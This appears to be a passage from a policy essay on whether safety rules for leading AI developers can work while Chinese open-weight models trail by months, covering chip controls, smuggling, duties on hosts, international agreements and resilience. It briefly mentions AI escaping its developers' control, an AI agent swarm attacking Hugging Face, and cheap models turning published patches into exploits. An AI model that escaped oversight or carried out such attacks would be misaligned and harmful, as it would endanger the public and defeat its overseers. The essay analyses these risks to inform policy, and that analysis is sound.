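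This matters most for people who want a slowdown of many years. The numbers support Lifland's view that America's lead over China is far too short to allow one. A seven-month lead would survive a five-year slowdown only if Chinese developers' dependence stayed above 88%, and a 12-month lead only if it stayed above 80%.

Leaders that slow down might also lose an advantage that is only beginning to appear. They can run more of the best AI systems than followers can to speed up their research, and Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap over the next few years. A waiting period before leaders use new models for research would reduce that advantage, unless followers waited as long to use their own.

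### Unregulated models already in use

Open-weight followers already have many customers. In July 2026, open-weight models from five Chinese companies held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)). OpenRouter's rankings overstate these models' popularity, because most people who use Claude, for example, get it elsewhere. But in November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

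Price is a large part of the appeal of open-weight models, and most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. A rule that made the leaders slower or more expensive would give customers another reason to switch.

Low prices help attackers too. In AISI's tests, one attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models had risen markedly since September. It said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but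 not a new type, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

That is reassuring about current attacks, but the lag may not always give defenders enough time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Attackers didn't need a model good enough to discover the weakness, because the published fix revealed it. To prevent this, Firefox's developers would have to deliver fixes faster, however far behind the open-weight models were.

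### How much activity would move

Leakage is the movement of risky activity from regulated to unregulated actors because of the regulation. It includes customers, researchers and investors leaving a regulated company because of a rule, but not a Chinese model catching up when it would have done so anyway. No one has measured leakage for frontier AI, but economists have measured it for banks.

British regulators used to set a separate capital requirement for each bank they supervised. Branches of foreign banks operated in the same market but did not have to meet those requirements. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* that regulated banks lent less when their requirements rose, while the foreign branches lent more. The extra lending offset about a third of the reduction.

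Leakage on that scale would still leave two-thirds of a rule's reduction in risky activity. But the activity that moves may become more dangerous. Suppose a rule removed nine units of risky work from careful developers and three units reappeared elsewhere. The overall danger would still fall if each unit that moved became less than three times as dangerous, but above that threshold the rule would make matters worse.

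Rules on the leading AI developers might at first drive less business to developers outside the rules than banking rules do, since customers who switch have to accept an older model. That deterrent would weaken if the rules helped the other developers catch up. Software is also easier to move across borders than a lending business, and a company that has built its products around a free model may never return to the leading developers.

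### When publishing everything would slow the race

Gan concludes that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, the race would slow to the pace the labs would choose together. This result is unexpected because most participants in the debate see open-weight developers as a way around limits on speed.

In Gan's model, complete publication means that all the labs advance together. A lab that does less research delays everyone equally, so it no longer lowers its own chance of winning the prize. It also bears the full danger of its own research. If it speeds up the common frontier slightly, it gets earlier arrival and added shared danger in the same proportion as if every lab had sped up slightly. It therefore weighs danger against delay just as the whole group would.

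With three labs, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 6%, the same drop as under a common rule, but without a regulator setting the pace.

Real developers are far from meeting these conditions. A lab that published its findings four months late would keep a four-month head start, which in Gan's model raises its chance of winning against two evenly matched rivals from 33% to 40%. Labs could also do some research in private and speed up again. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings without publishing their own. Sharing findings only with domestic labs would require a way to keep the findings in the country.

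The danger in the model is also limited to AI that escapes its developers' control, which leaves out attackers who might use what the labs publish. Publishing findings also differs from releasing weights. When Moonshot or Z.ai releases a model, the leaders can learn from it while keeping their own discoveries secret. They can still get ahead, so the release gives them no reason to slow down.

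## Extending limits to developers the rules miss

A Chinese developer can ignore California's safety law, but it still needs chips, customers and companies willing to run its models. Governments can put pressure on each of these, and the United States has tried hardest with chips.

### Chips and cloud computing

Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. A developer with fewer chips trains smaller models and tests fewer ideas, so the controls slow foreign followers whatever they think about safety. Anthropic considers computing power the most important ingredient in frontier AI and credits the controls with helping democracies stay ahead, though it also gains when its rivals are short of chips.

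Chinese developers have much less computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's total. China's own chip industry can't yet fill the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

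But smugglers evade the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. If a developer's computing power tripled every year, losing a third of it would set the developer back about four and a half months. That would be a useful addition to an average lag of seven months, but only if capability follows computing power closely. There is reason to doubt that it does, because Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with perhaps an eightieth of the computing power.

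Some of the smuggling allegedly went through Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts that in November 2023 Megaspeed had no customers, no experience running data centres and very little money. Three weeks after the US barred chip sales to companies headquartered in China, a new Singaporean firm took over Megaspeed, and Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later. Megaspeed then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without needing a licence. Nvidia reportedly put it on a "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers.

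Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. In November 2026 the US restricted this and began requiring licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power.

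That limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, which would take nearly eight months to train a model like Kimi K2.5 if they ran at 40% of their top speed. A cluster just below the limit would therefore be slow to train a frontier model, though it could easily run a finished one for paying customers. The rule counts linked data centres together, so developers can't avoid the limit by spreading a large training run across connected sites.

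Critics doubt that any of this will hold followers back for long. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little current or historical evidence that export controls create a lasting performance gap. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls, and made up for the weaker hardware with more efficient methods. China may also want fewer American chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent notes that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can legally buy, while they try to develop their own.

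As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, chip controls also can't stop a laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained, though they may slow the training of the next Chinese model.

### Market access and government purchasing

A government can make safety a condition of selling in its market. The EU AI Act does this, and it lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. Such rules influence only developers that want European customers, and even they may prefer to leave. In 2024 Meta complained that European regulation was unpredictable and did not release its image-reading Llama 3.2 models in Europe, which made those models no safer for people elsewhere.

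Governments are also large customers. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs of two House committees want to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want to build up American open models. Barring the models from contract work would affect the many large companies that do some work for the government.

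The closest precedent is Huawei. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's telecoms equipment and from hiring contractors that used it. Removing the equipment was slow and expensive for small American carriers. Congress provided $1.9 billion to help them replace Chinese equipment and had to add about $3 billion in 2024. Huawei remained the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, so the ban changed what Americans used much more than it weakened the company.

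A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts might protect contractors from hidden flaws, but it wouldn't reach criminals, who are the most likely to misuse a model. It would also give a developer like Moonshot no reason to be more careful, because nothing Moonshot did would lift the ban. If the government instead bought any model that passed a safety test, regardless of where it was made, it would reward caution. It might be hard for open-weight models to pass such a test, because users can remove their safeguards.

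### Duties on those who host or deploy models

Some models with published weights are too large to run on a laptop. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. Many people will therefore use a model this size through a hosting company, which could check its customers' identities, watch for signs of an attack and ban customers, much as Anthropic can with Claude users. A law could require every large host to do this, whoever made the model. It could also require companies that deploy AI agents to keep records of what the agents do and limit what the agents can do without approval.

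Rules of this kind already exist for some chips. Under conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), Chinese companies that buy licensed American chips must check their customers' identities to prevent unauthorised remote use. But this relies on buyers to supervise their own customers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that export controls on their own provide no way to verify how buyers use chips after the sale.

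Experience with image generators suggests that restricting one host can push models to another. In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. The news site 404 Media later reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A rule that places a duty on hosts would therefore have to cover all the large ones.

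Even then, skilled attackers could run the model themselves. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the 18 chips needed for Kimi K3 cost $54 an hour. An order that small would hardly stand out among a cloud company's legitimate orders. Smaller models can run on a single computer. Duties on hosts are therefore more likely to stop careless amateurs and operations that need thousands of chips than to stop a competent criminal group.

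### China's own rules

Developers outside American law may still be regulated elsewhere. For instance, the standards that accompany China's 2023 rules on public AI services require a chatbot in official tests to refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of those it should. Many of the forbidden topics are political, so a high score is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The rules also exempt models that a company has not offered to the public in mainland China.

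Chinese officials recognise some of the dangers that worry American developers. A government-backed framework published in September 2025 covers loss of human control and help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, although it is guidance without penalties.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas, but not from offering access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and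 the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

As drafted, these controls would leave most open-weight releases unrestricted. But they would also create a licensing system that Beijing could tighten if it came to see open release as dangerous. Beijing could then stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing a model, which an American law could not do. It would still have no power over copies already downloaded abroad.

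### Agreement between governments

Amodei's plan for pacing AI development has three steps. Companies first let in outside evaluators, then companies and governments in democratic countries agree on common limits, and finally the democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, he restated the last step as cooperating with China on safety while keeping export controls.

These aims may conflict. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September call for a slowdown as fearmongering. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, attribute this reaction partly to China's fierce opposition to American containment, which the chip controls can only reinforce. They think Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. But the controls might also help negotiations, since a country with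 fewer chips has more to gain from an agreement that slows its rival.

So far the two governments have agreed to something much smaller. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they decided to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent later said the talks would also cover sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent said the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans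 should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

A quick warning could help contain an accident like the Hugging Face break-in and keep the other side from mistaking it for an attack. But it would do little to help either side slow down, because each would learn about the other's accidents and not its progress.

The channel may not last either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the two countries held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not survive the change of American administration. The delegations were also badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the US sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

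The AI Futures Project wants a far more ambitious deal. Lifland says an early American pause would buy time and show China that the US was serious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the agreements the group favours. The US and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents. Kimi K2.5's training run was six times larger than the ban would have allowed. If China refused any deal, Lifland's group would want the US to try to slow Chinese development by other means.

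### The problem of verification

Such an agreement would do little if either side could cheat unnoticed. The US and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on inspections. They first limited missile numbers in 1972, when both could count launchers by satellite.

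Chips are probably the easiest thing to count in AI. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods that governments could introduce in about a year. Different methods check whether chips are still where they should be, who is using them, and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden purpose. They designed these methods for export controls but think the same methods could also help monitor international agreements.

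Chips that have already disappeared are a serious problem. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggling into China differ by about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, more than all the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The smuggled chips probably belong to many owners, and gathering them in one place would require a huge amount of electricity, which satellites or power records might reveal. Even so, an inspector who counted only the legal chips could miss enough to supply a leading developer.

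Verification also gets harder as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, a forbidden training run that needs 9,000 chips today will need about 1,000 in two years. The science of verification is also young, and Leicht and Singer say it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. That is a good argument for funding the research before governments have a deal to verify.

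### Preparing for the developers who escape

If governments can't reach every developer, they can try to make society harder to hurt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes the world. Resilience has a big practical advantage over chip controls and treaties because it requires no cooperation from Beijing and works even against unknown developers.

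Protecting the public depends on timing. Suppose followers reach a dangerous capability *L* months after the leaders, and defenders need *T* months to prepare after seeing it. If *T* is longer than *L*, the public is exposed for *T* − *L* months. Developers and governments can shorten that exposure by slowing the followers, which increases *L*, or by building resilience, which reduces *T*.

Encryption is a current example. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They kept their methods secret and plan to switch their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. Followers seven months behind could find the same weaknesses by July 2027, or earlier, because the discoveries came before the announcement. The two companies may switch just in time, but many other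 organisations probably won't, since the US government had been planning to take until 2035 to move its own systems.

Resilience works well against ordinary cyberattacks because they are frequent, defenders learn from each one, and good security practice already stops most of them. Biological weapons are harder to defend against because some defences take longer to develop than followers take to catch up. Britain authorised the first fully tested coronavirus vaccine almost 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. But governments can prepare other defences in advance. For example, they can require companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, which obstructs attackers whichever AI model they used.

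Losing control of a very capable system is a different kind of problem. Secure networks and strict limits on AI agents would help against something like the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, but a system much more capable than its defenders could look for whatever they had overlooked. The defenders might not survive their first serious failure long enough to learn from it. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. If they are right, resilience could deal with most of the danger. If automating AI research quickly leads to superintelligence, as Lifland's group fears, institutions would have very little time to adapt.

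### Which remedy suits which danger

Rules for the leading developers work best against dangers that only the most capable models can cause.

| Danger | Models that could cause it | What binding the leaders achieves | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using known methods | Many, including models anyone can already download | Little | Duties on hosts, better security |
| Attacks using newly discovered weaknesses | The most capable models at first, followers' models later | Gives defenders time to prepare | Chip controls, faster repairs |
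| Biological weapons | Any model past a certain capability | Gives defenders time to prepare | Limits on releasing weights, DNA screening |
| Loss of control over a very capable system | The most capable models at first, followers' models later | Reduces the earliest danger | A verified international agreement |

Once any capable model is enough to cause the harm, stricter rules for the leading developers achieve little. Safeguards on Claude don't affect a criminal who can download GLM-5.2. Governments could still prevent the next release of this kind if they acted before a developer published the weights.

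Binding only the leading developers may be enough to prevent loss of control until a follower reaches the same capability. At Chinese developers' average lag, that would take about seven months. Tighter chip controls might add a few more months, and careful leaders could use the time to study their models and build defences. If making superintelligent AI safe takes many years, as Lifland expects, only an agreement that also binds the followers could provide enough time.
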